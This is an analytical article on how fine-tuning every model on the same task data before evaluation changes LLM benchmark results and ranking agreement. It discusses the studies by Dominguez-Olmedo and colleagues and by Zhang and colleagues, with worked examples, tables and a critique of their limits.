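The command scores the model before and after training, so one run gives both the direct-evaluation and fine-tuned results. The ARC-Easy example selects the checkpoint by accuracy corrected for answer length. The example does not set a learning rate, so a user repeating the published search presumably has to rerun the command with different rates.

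The documentation lists all 61 models and 24 benchmarks from the paper, and the code also accepts other language models from Hugging Face. Before adding a benchmark, a user has to check that it has a training set by looking for `training_split` in its configuration file. A separate notebook reproduces the paper's figures.

Those configuration files belong to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. Both studies used it for scoring. Its public prompts help different researchers ask the questions in the same way, and it can score models with LoRA additions. Hugging Face's leaderboard also used it, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied the leaderboard's settings.

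The LM-Harmony project also has a public leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores after fine-tuning. It is intended for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data.

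## Why the same fine-tuning can cancel unequal preparation

Fine-tuning can change which of two models comes out ahead even if it teaches neither of them anything new about the subject. Here is an invented example. On a benchmark with four options per question, suppose a model answers correctly when it knows the answer and also manages the format, and guesses at random the rest of the time. If it knows a share k of the answers and manages the format on a share f of the questions, and the two are unrelated, then

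score = kf + 0.25 × (1 − kf).

Model A can answer 70% of the questions correctly but uses the lettered format only half the time. Model B can answer 60% correctly and always uses the format.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51% | 70% |
| After fine-tuning that gives both models full command of the format | 77.5% | 70% |
| After fine-tuning that brings A to only 80% command | 67% | 70% |

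As released, B scores 19 points higher than A although it has less knowledge. After fine-tuning, both models have fully learned the format, so they differ only in knowledge and A scores higher. Fine-tuning doesn't raise B's score because B had already fully learned the format.

If fine-tuning stops too early, A improves by 16 points but still ranks below B. A overtakes B only when its command of the format exceeds 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. Fine-tuning can therefore remove most of the unfairness and still leave two models in the wrong order.

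### Saturation

The method works best if every model reaches saturation. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, set out the reasoning formally. They treat a model's score as a function v(q, e) of its capability q and its effort e, which is all the training it has had for that benchmark, from its developer and the evaluator together. They make three assumptions:

- With equal effort, a more capable model scores higher.
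- More effort never lowers a score, but each further step helps less, and the score approaches a limit.
- The extra effort that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

Shared fine-tuning does not make the models' total effort equal, since a model that started with more practice still has more at the end. It makes the difference matter less. Chen and colleagues describe learning curves with the formula

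log(s / (1 − s)) = α + β log(1 + e),

where s is the score, rescaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores the model can reach. Take two identical models, one of which has already trained for 1,000 steps on the task. Their values of log(1 + e) are 6.9 and 0. After 3,000 more steps each, the values are 8.3 and 8.0, so the head start has almost gone. A head start of 100,000 steps would be much harder to cancel. The values would begin at 11.5 and 0, and after the same 3,000 steps they would still be 11.5 and 8.0. How much fine-tuning is enough depends on how much practice the best-prepared model has had, and the evaluator usually doesn't know that.

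As effort grows without limit, head starts stop mattering and only capability affects the scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the more capable model then scores higher. However, their assumptions guarantee only that it does not score lower, because two learning curves can differ at every finite amount of effort and still meet in the limit. If a benchmark is so easy that both models end near 100%, no amount of shared fine-tuning will separate them.

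To check the assumptions, the researchers fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. They used size as a stand-in for capability and assumed that models from one family had received about the same preparation. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the larger models stayed ahead and all the curves flattened. The researchers used the fitted curves to calculate the fewest extra training steps that would let any of the models overtake the next larger one. The minimum was 18 steps without shared fine-tuning and 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps.

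The larger number is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates to well over 100 times the training the researchers ran. The assumptions largely held on the other benchmarks, with a few anomalies. On some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, a smaller model could not catch up with a larger one. But these models differ greatly in size, and models with similar scores on a real leaderboard would be easier to reorder.

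The rising cost of overtaking also changes developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models this as a game in which the evaluator first fixes the amount of shared fine-tuning. Each developer then decides how much benchmark-specific training to add at its own expense, and receives a reward that depends on its model's rank. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer can improve on by changing only its own. The only possible equilibrium here is that nobody adds any training and the models rank by capability. It exists only if overtaking the next model always costs at least as much as the higher rank is worth. When 18 steps are enough to gain a place, that condition easily fails, and some developer always has a reason to train a little more for the test. With enough shared fine-tuning, the condition holds. The game leaves out noise in the scores and assumes that developers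 know how capable their rivals' models are, which real developers can only estimate.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give some evidence from the older models on whether the datasets in the 2024 recipe were large enough for saturation. They tested these models at several points during fine-tuning. At each point, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of pretraining compute and measured how much of the variation in accuracy the line explained.

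| Examples seen | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 52% |
| 6,400 | 80% | – |
| 16,000 | 91% | 67% |
| 64,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 320,000 | – | 86% |

Unequal preparation scatters models around the line, so a better fit suggests that differences in preparation are shrinking. On MMLU, the improvement in fit had slowed by 64,000 examples, and the full recipe continued to about 300,000 (100,000 examples, three times each). On GSM8K, the fit was still improving noticeably at 320,000 examples, and the full recipe continued to about 1.8 million. This measure is indirect, because the fit also improves when small models begin to score above chance.

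### A causal model of the newer models' lead

At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a causal model to estimate how much of this lead came from training on the test task. It has four variables: whether a model is newer (N), its pretraining compute (C), how much it trained on the test task (T) and its accuracy (A). When a model was trained affects both C and T, because developers' choices changed over time. More compute may also mean more training on the test task, since larger datasets tend to contain more of it. N, C and T all affect accuracy. In simplified form,

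T = f(C) + φN + noise

A = g(C) + γT + ψN + noise.

The curves f and g describe the influence of compute. φ (phi) is how much more the newer models trained on the test task, and γ (gamma) is how much each unit of that training adds to accuracy. Their product γφ is the indirect effect of being newer, which comes through training on the test task. ψ (psi) is the direct effect, meaning everything else that might make newer models better at equal compute, such as cleaner data or a better architecture.

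The researchers could not measure T, partly because it is often unclear which data should count, so they set it by fine-tuning every model on the same data. In the notation of causal analysis, this is the intervention do(T = t), which gives T the same value t in every model. The term γt is then a constant, and any lead newer models still have at equal compute is an estimate of ψ. Subtracting each model's score after fine-tuning from its score before fine-tuning gives the indirect effect, because ψN appears in both scores and cancels.

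| Effect of being newer (standard error) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through training on the test task | 0.071 (0.018) | 0.168 (0.032) |
| Direct | −0.004 (0.009) | 0.000 (0.032) |

By these estimates, training on the test task accounts for a lead of 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and all other factors combined have no detectable effect. These figures differ slightly from the original leads because this analysis uses a more flexible curve for compute.

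The result depends on several assumptions. One is that fine-tuning brings all the models to the same T. Since some begin with more practice than others, this is possible only if they reach saturation. The evidence for saturation is that the older models caught up with the newer ones, but the causal model is supposed to explain that same result, so it can't establish saturation on its own.

Fine-tuning after pretraining must also have much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining, which is how many developers prepare their models. It must not change anything else that affects the score. If it damaged some models, the damage would look like the loss of an advantage from earlier training on the task. More generally, the causal model attributes any advantage that disappears after fine-tuning to training on the test task, even if it came from something else.

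The equations also assume that a unit of T helps every model equally, which is doubtful for very small models. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks, including the logic test LogiQA, because on each more than 20% of their models did not improve with fine-tuning. Most of the models that did not improve had fewer than 500 million parameters.

### Tests of the explanation

Fine-tuning all 56 base models on the same data reduced the gap between newer and older models to about half a point on both MMLU and GSM8K, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored at chance level rose by more than ten points. The newer models gained comparatively little, just as model B gained nothing in the invented example.

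Other ways of grouping the models gave similar results. The lead of models trained on both English and Chinese fell from 9 points to about 1 on MMLU and from 12 to about 1 on GSM8K. Among the 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the newer ones' lead on MMLU fell from 6.3 points to 0.1. On GSM8K it fell from 15.4 to 2.7, which is still a larger gap than remained among the base models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three model families that probably had very different preparation. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 had instruction data in its pretraining, Llama 2 trained mostly on web text, and Pythia trained on a curated collection that probably contained little task data. As released, Qwen 1.5 was clearly the best for its compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance level. After fine-tuning, the three families followed nearly the same trend. Across all the models, fine-tuning changed a model's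 MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average, and by as many as 16.

These comparisons still rely on release dates and guesses about training data. To control preparation directly, the researchers took older models with at least 7 × 10²¹ operations of pretraining compute, the level of the smallest newer model. They kept one copy of each as a control and fine-tuned another on the task data for one epoch. The fine-tuned copies outscored the controls by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than the newer models' original lead, as one would expect if only some of the newer models had trained on task-relevant data, since all the fine-tuned copies had.

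The researchers then fine-tuned both groups further on the task data, and the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark, which was not significant. This is the best evidence that shared fine-tuning can cancel a head start. The two groups came from the same pretrained models, so differences in knowledge, data quality or architecture cannot explain the lead or its disappearance. The treated copies also finished with more total practice than the controls but gained almost nothing from the extra practice, as expected if both groups had reached saturation.

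However, the experiment was an easy case for the method, because the treated copies had already been trained on the same data that the researchers later used to fine-tune both groups. A developer may have used better or quite different examples, and shared fine-tuning might not cancel that advantage as completely.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only a model's compute and benchmark score. With the older models as released, it was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, where chance is 50%. After the older models were fine-tuned on 64,000 task examples, its accuracy fell to 52.2% and 52.5%. This agrees with the other results but adds only modest support, because the classifier had few models to learn from and was not very accurate on MMLU even before the fine-tuning.

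The gap may also have vanished because fine-tuning suits newer models less well. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which longer pretraining makes a model adapt worse. The paper reports this in models of several sizes and architectures, and its theory predicts the most harm when the fine-tuning task is unlike the pretraining. Newer models tend to be trained on more text relative to their size. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with about 29 for Llama 2 70B. If such models lose some ability when an evaluator fine-tunes them, older models could reach the same scores without having the same knowledge.

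Overtraining is unlikely to explain most of the change, though it could hide a small real lead for the newer models. The learning-rate check moved the MMLU gap by only one point, which is evidence against a large effect, although a better rate may not fully fix a model that adapts poorly. Two other pieces of evidence do not depend on how well newer models adapt: the control and treated groups had identical pretraining, and the newer models had no significant lead in the cloze format even before fine-tuning.

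### Benchmarks where a gap remains

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on five benchmarks from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard: GPQA, MuSR, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question), BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH). For MATH Level 5, they reused the models fine-tuned on mathematics, and for the other four, they reused the models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

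| Benchmark | Newer models' lead as released (points) | Lead after fine-tuning (points) | Significant after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |

The lead almost disappeared on GPQA and MuSR. On MMLU-Pro it fell by only a third, and on MATH Level 5 by about a fifth. (The text of the paper appears to swap these two percentages, but the plotted values give this order.)

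The researchers suggest that the training data did not match MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 closely enough. Most of the multiple-choice training examples had four options, so the models had little practice answering with the letters after D, which MMLU-Pro also uses. MATH Level 5 contains much more LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, than the mathematics training examples.

They tested the first suggestion by randomly removing six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, leaving four options. On this version, newer models led by 4.9 points as released and by 1.6 points after fine-tuning, a lead that was no longer significant. Fine-tuning removed about two thirds of the lead, compared with one third with ten options. This supports the idea that a format mismatch was part of the problem, but it does not show that a better match would remove the whole lead. Removing wrong options also makes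 the questions easier.

The researchers ran no similar test for MATH Level 5. More suitable training data might close the gap, but newer models may simply be better at hard mathematics. Fine-tuning every model on problems with the same notation and difficulty would help decide between these explanations.

### Whether no significant gap means no gap

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no difference, but usually with some real differences too. A rough 95% range for an estimate is two standard errors either way. For the direct effect on MMLU, this range runs from about 2 points behind to 1.4 points ahead for the newer models, which excludes anything close to their original 7-point lead. On GSM8K, it runs from about 6 points behind to 6 points ahead, so the newer models could still have a real lead of about 6 points. That is more than a third of 16.8 points, the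 estimated effect of training on the test task in the causal model.

Whether a lead is significant also depends on how widely the scores scatter. On the newer benchmarks, a lead of 1.3 points on MATH Level 5 was significant, while leads of 1.5 on BBH and 1.6 on four-option MMLU-Pro were not. This difference in significance doesn't show that fine-tuning equalised the models on BBH but not on MATH.

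Choosing in advance the smallest lead that matters, then checking whether the data rule it out, would be a stronger test. With a threshold of 2 points, the MMLU result would rule out a lead that large for the newer models, but the GSM8K result would not. Testing more model families would narrow the range of leads consistent with the data.

Developers could have made progress even if the direct effect were exactly zero. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B, which had similar pretraining compute, performed about equally well. They call such matches noteworthy because the usual scaling laws predict that a small model trained on so much text uses compute less efficiently than a larger one trained on less. Better data or methods may have made up the difference. If so, the gain would be a smaller model that is much cheaper to run and fine-tune, but a comparison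 at equal compute would show no lead for the newer model.

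## Do the rankings agree across benchmarks?

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, it should distort them differently on each benchmark, because a model can be well prepared for one and badly prepared for another. Fine-tuning all the models for each benchmark should then bring the rankings closer together. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 24 benchmarks, and average agreement rose from a Kendall's τ of 0.52 to 0.76. Agreement was much weaker among models of similar size, and people often have to choose between such models.

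### The overall result

The study ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, once as released and once after fine-tuning, with no solved examples in the prompt either time. Agreement between the rankings, measured by τ, was higher after fine-tuning for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs. At a τ of 0.52, two benchmarks rank roughly 440 of those pairs (24%) in opposite orders. At a τ of 0.76, they do so for roughly 220 (12%).

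Fine-tuning raised agreement most for the pairs of benchmarks that had disagreed most. For the models as released, the lowest τ was −0.11, between NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine) and WiC (which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). After fine-tuning, that pair reached 0.68, and no pair was below 0.59. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which already agreed most, had little room to improve and went from 0.86 to 0.90.

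NQ-Open had been the clearest outlier. Its average τ with the other 23 benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. It is one of only two benchmarks in the study on which the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one, so a model that knows the answer can still lose marks for how it words it. As released, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th on NQ-Open, two places below Pythia-410M, which has about a thirty-fifth of its parameters. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 14th and Pythia-410M 58th. Gemma-2-9B came first both times, but its instruction-tuned version moved from 17th to 2nd. (These positions come from a plot that lines up the NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge rankings as closely as the margins of error allow, so they are approximate.)

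The figure of 274 out of 276 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pairs are far from independent. Each benchmark appears in 23 of them, and all the pairs use the same 61 models. Still, every benchmark's average agreement with the others rose by at least 0.13.

The result also held in the first version of the paper, where Zhang and colleagues used one learning rate for every model and τ still rose for 95% of the benchmark pairs. Results for individual benchmarks varied more between versions. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the average τ under direct evaluation was 0.23 in the first version and 0.34 in the final one, although both used the same models.

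### Benchmarks on the same subject

Some researchers think disagreement between benchmarks is informative because models have different strengths. They advise someone who needs a model for mathematics to look at a mathematics benchmark. That advice is only useful if the mathematics benchmarks agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues sorted their benchmarks into six subjects and averaged τ within each one.

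| Subject | Benchmarks | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

(The text of the paper at one point gives 0.52 for language understanding as released, but the plotted values average 0.54.)

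Each of the last three rows is based on a single pair of benchmarks. For mathematics, the pair is GSM8K and MathQA, which consists of multiple-choice word problems. When the models were scored as released, their GSM8K ranking agreed more closely with their ranking on MNLI (0.65), which asks whether one sentence follows from another and contains no mathematics, than with their ranking on MathQA (0.55). After fine-tuning, MathQA was GSM8K's closest match at 0.84, although MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, was almost as close at 0.82.

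After fine-tuning, a benchmark's subject had little effect on how well its model ranking agreed with those from other benchmarks. Language-understanding benchmarks had an average τ of 0.75 with each other and 0.76 with question-answering benchmarks. The lowest average between two subjects was 0.66, for mathematics with physics, biology and chemistry. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with more potential in one area tend to have more in the others.

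The two benchmark pairs that agreed less after fine-tuning both include Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its τ with MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and its τ with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59. The second drop is more surprising because both tests are meant to measure common sense. The paper doesn't explain either drop, and two declines among 276 pairs could be chance.

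The language-understanding tests account for a large part of the overall gain. They make up nine of the 24 benchmarks, so at least one of them appears in 171 of the 276 pairs. Weighting the subject averages by the number of pairs gives the following split:

| Benchmark pairs | Number | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With at least one language-understanding test | 171 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
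| With none | 105 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Many of the nine are short classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive. A model that has not been trained on such a task may do badly at it for reasons unrelated to its general ability. Among the other 15 benchmarks, which include most of the question-answering tests used to compare language models, fine-tuning raised τ by about 0.15 instead of 0.24. That is still a clear improvement, but the 0.24 figure depends a good deal on the mix of benchmarks.

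### Solved examples, ties and larger test sets

Fine-tuning takes far more work than putting a few solved examples in the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the examples would be enough. They tested all the models again as released, with five examples in each prompt. They also checked in two ways whether random error in the scores could explain the disagreement.

| Comparison | As released, no examples | As released, five examples | After fine-tuning |
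|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Insignificant differences counted as ties | 0.58 | – | 0.77 |
| Ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Putting five examples in the prompt improved agreement a little over a third as much as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning gave higher agreement for 89% of benchmark pairs and a higher average for every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues regard examples in the prompt as a weaker form of the same preparation, and the results fit that view, since agreement rises with more preparation.

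How much the examples helped varied a lot between benchmarks. On SST-2, the film review test, the average τ with other benchmarks was 0.50 with no examples, 0.62 with five and 0.65 after fine-tuning, so five examples gave most of the improvement that fine-tuning did. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the figures were 0.47, 0.49 and 0.71, so the examples barely helped. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the models gets some of the benefit from a five-example prompt, but cannot count on it for a particular benchmark.

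Two near-equal models that swap places by luck lower τ as much as a real reversal does. To allow for this, the researchers treated two models as tied on a benchmark if their scores did not differ significantly at the 95% level. They then used a version of Kendall's measure that handles ties:

τ-b = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of model pairs that the first and second benchmark can tell apart. With four models there are six pairs. If the first benchmark separates all six and the second separates only three, and they agree about those three, τ-b is 3/√18, or about 0.71. Two benchmarks can therefore get a low τ-b without ever contradicting each other, if one of them leaves many models tied.

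By this measure, average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.58 for the models as released and 0.77 after fine-tuning. Counting near-equal models as tied raised agreement for the released models by only 0.06. The increase should have been much larger if luck among near-equal models had caused most of the original disagreement.

However, agreement between some benchmarks fell sharply after fine-tuning, which the averages don't show. In the published values, τ-b is lower after fine-tuning for about 35 of the 276 pairs, compared with two for the ordinary τ. About two thirds of the 35 involve SST-2 or SciQ. The largest drop is between SST-2 and RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where τ-b fell from 0.76 to 0.35. Within physics, biology and chemistry, τ-b fell from 0.74 to 0.64, although the paper's figure caption describes an improvement within and between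 all the subjects.

A likely reason is that SST-2 and SciQ are easy. After fine-tuning, many of the models probably score so close together that the benchmark can no longer separate them, which lowers its τ-b. If so, these rankings mainly contain less information than the others, rather than contradicting them. Evaluators who fine-tune models before comparing them should therefore avoid benchmarks where most models end up near the top score.

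Larger test sets reduce random error in the scores. On the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, agreement between the rankings of the models as released was 0.51, practically the same as on all 24, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than small test sets. After fine-tuning, agreement on the ten was 0.80, slightly higher than on the full set, which suggests that random error causes some of the remaining disagreement. But the ten also differ from the other 14 in subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test-set size.

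### Models of similar size and from the same family

The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their pretraining compute varies even more. Among the models with published token counts, Llama 3 8B used about 5,700 times as much compute as Pythia 70M. Almost any reasonable test will rank Llama 3 8B higher. Many such easy comparisons will produce a high τ even if the benchmarks rank models of similar ability differently.

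This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 60 models, ten in each of six sizes, and every benchmark ranks larger models above smaller ones but orders models of the same size at random. Of the 1,770 pairs of models, 1,500 differ in size, and the benchmarks always agree on those. Two benchmarks will agree on about half of the other 270 by chance, so the agreements and disagreements roughly cancel. This gives a τ of about 1,500/1,770, or 0.85, even though the benchmarks give no consistent information about models of the same size.

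This does not undermine the comparison between the two methods, because direct evaluation used the same 61 models and reached only 0.52. It does mean that the figure of 0.76 would not carry over to a narrower group of models. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within each size band and each model family that had at least five models. (The model counts below for the size bands follow the sizes in the models' names.)

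| Group | Models | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 12 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 11 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 5 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 5 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Llama family | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Pythia family | 8 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Qwen family | 26 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
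| Gemma family | 8 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Yi family | 7 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| All models | 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Agreement rose in every group but remained low in several. The eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters form 28 pairs. Two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 17 of these pairs before fine-tuning and about 18 after. Random rankings would agree on 14 on average. Even after fine-tuning, the order of these models on one benchmark does little to predict their order on another.

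The τ for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters may be even less informative than it looks. This band has four Yi models and Pythia 6.9B, which was pretrained with about a ninth as much compute as the Yi model that used the least. Suppose every benchmark puts Pythia last and ranks the Yi models at random. The benchmarks would then agree on all four pairs that include Pythia and, on average, on three of the other six, which gives a τ of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The actual value after fine-tuning was 0.42. The τ for this band is therefore hardly evidence that the benchmarks agreed about the Yi models, though it does not prove that they disagreed completely.

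Zhang and colleagues reply that they expect lower agreement within a size band. A model's potential depends strongly on its pretraining compute, they argue, so comparing models of the same size removes the main signal that tells them apart. The family results support this explanation. The eight Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens, and the largest used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. After fine-tuning, any two benchmarks ranked fewer than two of the 28 pairs of Pythia models differently, on average. The Yi models differ in compute by less than a factor of two, which the researchers suggest is probably why their τ barely changed. The band under 1 billion parameters also fits the explanation, since its largest model has about 11 times as many parameters as its smallest.

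The reply explains the low figures, but they are still a problem for users. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for choosing a model to adapt, and a user whose hardware can run a 7-billion-parameter model will mostly compare models of about that size. That user already knows that a 14-billion-parameter model is probably better than one with 1 billion, so the relevant figure for them is closer to 0.28 than to 0.76.

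The remaining disagreement has two possible explanations. The models in a band may be almost equally good, so that their order is mostly luck and a wrong choice matters little. Or they may differ in their strengths, with one better at mathematics and another at medicine. The benchmarks would then be correctly measuring different strengths, and the buyer should fine-tune the candidates on data from the intended task. The size-band figures use the ordinary τ, which does not separate near-ties from real contradictions. A version that counted insignificant differences as ties would help show which explanation is right, but with only five to 12 models per band, the answer might still be unclear.

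The abstract of the paper's first version described "near-perfect agreement" within the same model family after fine-tuning, but the final abstract omits this claim. The description fits Pythia, at 0.88, and perhaps Qwen, at 0.79, but not Yi.

These results also limit how far evaluators could offset the extra work of fine-tuning by running fewer benchmarks. One or two benchmarks may be enough to rank a pool that ranges from very small to large models. To choose among models of the same size, an evaluator would still need several benchmarks, or one very close to the intended use.

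### Which benchmarks the study left out

The reported averages include all 24 benchmarks, and Zhang writes in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that the improvement holds across all of them with "no cherry-picking". But the researchers chose those 24 from the 37 benchmarks in EleutherAI's evaluation program that had at least 1,000 training examples.

| Benchmarks left out | Reason given |
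|---|---|
| DROP, CoQA, ReCoRD, bAbI, WebQA, TriviaQA, FLD | Models must write their answers, which takes a lot of compute and is too hard for the smallest models |
| MedQA, LogiQA, MuTual, MELA, SWAG | More than 20% of models did not improve with fine-tuning |
| PAWS | Its ranking as released had a negative τ with 23 other benchmarks |

The middle row is the most worrying because it excludes benchmarks based on how well fine-tuning worked on them, which removes those where the method was most likely to fail. Most of the models that did not improve were very small and may have been too weak for the tasks, but an evaluator using the method on a new benchmark could run into the same problem.

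Adding these five benchmarks would create 130 new benchmark pairs, for a total of 406. If the new pairs had an average τ of only 0.52 after fine-tuning, the overall average would fall from 0.76 to about 0.68. For the overall average to fall to 0.52, the new pairs would need an average τ of about 0.01, meaning the five rankings were almost unrelated to the others. Excluding the five may therefore have made the improvement look somewhat larger, but is very unlikely to account for all of it.

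Leaving out PAWS probably made the improvement from fine-tuning look smaller. Its ranking ran against nearly all the others, so including it would have lowered the average agreement under direct evaluation and left more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to an unusual prompt in the evaluation program. Fine-tuning might have corrected it, since it gives models practice with whatever prompt a benchmark uses. NQ-Open also had a slightly negative τ with three benchmarks before fine-tuning, but the researchers kept it.

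The seven benchmarks with written answers are a more serious gap, because people mostly use language models to write things. Of the 24 benchmarks in the study, only NQ-Open and GSM8K require written answers. For the other 22, the evaluator only compares the probabilities of a few fixed answers. Between NQ-Open and GSM8K, τ rose from 0.06 to 0.62, which is still below the average for all pairs. This is only one pair, though, and its answers are short facts and solutions to school mathematics problems. The study has no results for programming, long documents or conversation.

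Most of the benchmarks also date from before 2022, because newer ones seldom come with a training set, as Zhang and colleagues note in the first version. All 61 models came out before 2025. The study is good evidence that shared fine-tuning makes rankings more consistent on established multiple-choice tests for small and medium-sized models. It leaves open whether shared fine-tuning would do the same for the largest models on difficult recent benchmarks.

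### Independent evidence

The machine learning conference ICLR accepted the study by Zhang and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2026, but peer reviewers do not normally repeat experiments, especially ones this large (1,464 fine-tuned models). The closest work to an independent replication comes from the Technical University of Munich. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* prepared models by reinforcement learning (training by reward) instead of ordinary fine-tuning, and the correlation between their rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. These values are for ρ, so they are not directly comparable with the rise in τ from 0.55 to 0.84 that Zhang and colleagues found for the same two benchmarks. Still, agreement between the rankings increased in both studies, although the Munich result covers only mathematics.

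## What scores track after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, the 61 models rank in much the same order on a school mathematics test and a set of medical exam questions. The two tests share no subject matter, so the agreement must come from something more general about the models. To find it, Zhang and colleagues analysed the table of scores behind the rankings and compared the rankings with how well each model predicts ordinary text.

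### Principal component analysis of the scores

Principal component analysis summarises a large table with a few numbers per row. Here the table has a row for each of 61 models and a column for each of 24 benchmarks.

1. Rescale each column so that every benchmark has an average of 0 and the same spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of the 24 scores that spreads the models out as much as possible. This is the first principal component.
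3. Find the weighted sum that spreads the models out most while having no correlation with the first. This is the second component. Continue until nothing is left to explain.

Each component accounts for a share of the total variance in the table, and the shares add up to 100%. The first share is high when benchmarks rise and fall together. If every pair of the 24 benchmarks had the same correlation r, it would be

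(1 + 23r) / 24.

Unrelated benchmarks would give about 4%, and perfectly correlated ones 100%.

The first component accounted for 70% of the variance for the models as released and 86% after fine-tuning. By the formula, this means the typical correlation between two benchmarks rose from about 0.69 to 0.85. The first component's share also rose within each family that Zhang and colleagues analysed separately.

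| Models | First component, as released | First component, after fine-tuning | Second component, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 70% | 86% | 7% |
| Qwen | 74% | 93% | 2% |
| Gemma | 58% | 92% | 3% |
| Llama | 69% | 90% | 4% |
| Pythia | 61% | 89% | 8% |
| Yi | 48% | 67% | 17% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the table of fine-tuned scores as "essentially rank one". In a table of rank one, a single number for each model and a single number for each benchmark reproduce every entry. With the benchmark averages added back, the score of model i on benchmark j would be

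average of benchmark j + aᵢ × bⱼ,

where aᵢ is the model's general level and bⱼ is how strongly the benchmark responds to it. Suppose one benchmark has an average of 60 and a b of 10, and another has an average of 40 and a b of 5. A model with a = 2 would score 80 and 50, and a model with a = −1 would score 50 and 35. Every benchmark with a positive b would rank the models identically, so τ would be 1 throughout. The real τ of 0.76 shows how much room the word "essentially" leaves.

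The first-component score also tends to rise with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues plotted the 37 models whose developers have published the number of training tokens. They give no correlation figure, but in a rough check of their published values, the model with more compute has the higher score in about 94% of pairs that differ in compute. One exception is Gemma-7B, which scores higher than Llama-3-8B with less than half the compute, so compute doesn't fully determine the score even among base models of about the same size. The plot also leaves out 24 models, including the highest scorer, Qwen2.5-14B.

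### The remaining 14%

Some of the variance outside the first component must be random error, since every test set is finite. LoRA may also have adapted some models less completely than others. But random error would be spread across the other 23 components, at an average of about 0.6% each. The second component alone holds 7%, which is too much for chance, so the models probably differ in at least one other consistent way.

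The published τ values give a hint of what scores may track after fine-tuning. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, agrees closely with HellaSwag (0.90) and with the search questions in NQ-Open (0.82), but less with GSM8K (0.64). CommonsenseQA agrees much better with the word problems in MathQA (0.85) than with PIQA (0.67), although both it and PIQA concern common sense. These groups don't match the benchmarks' stated subjects.

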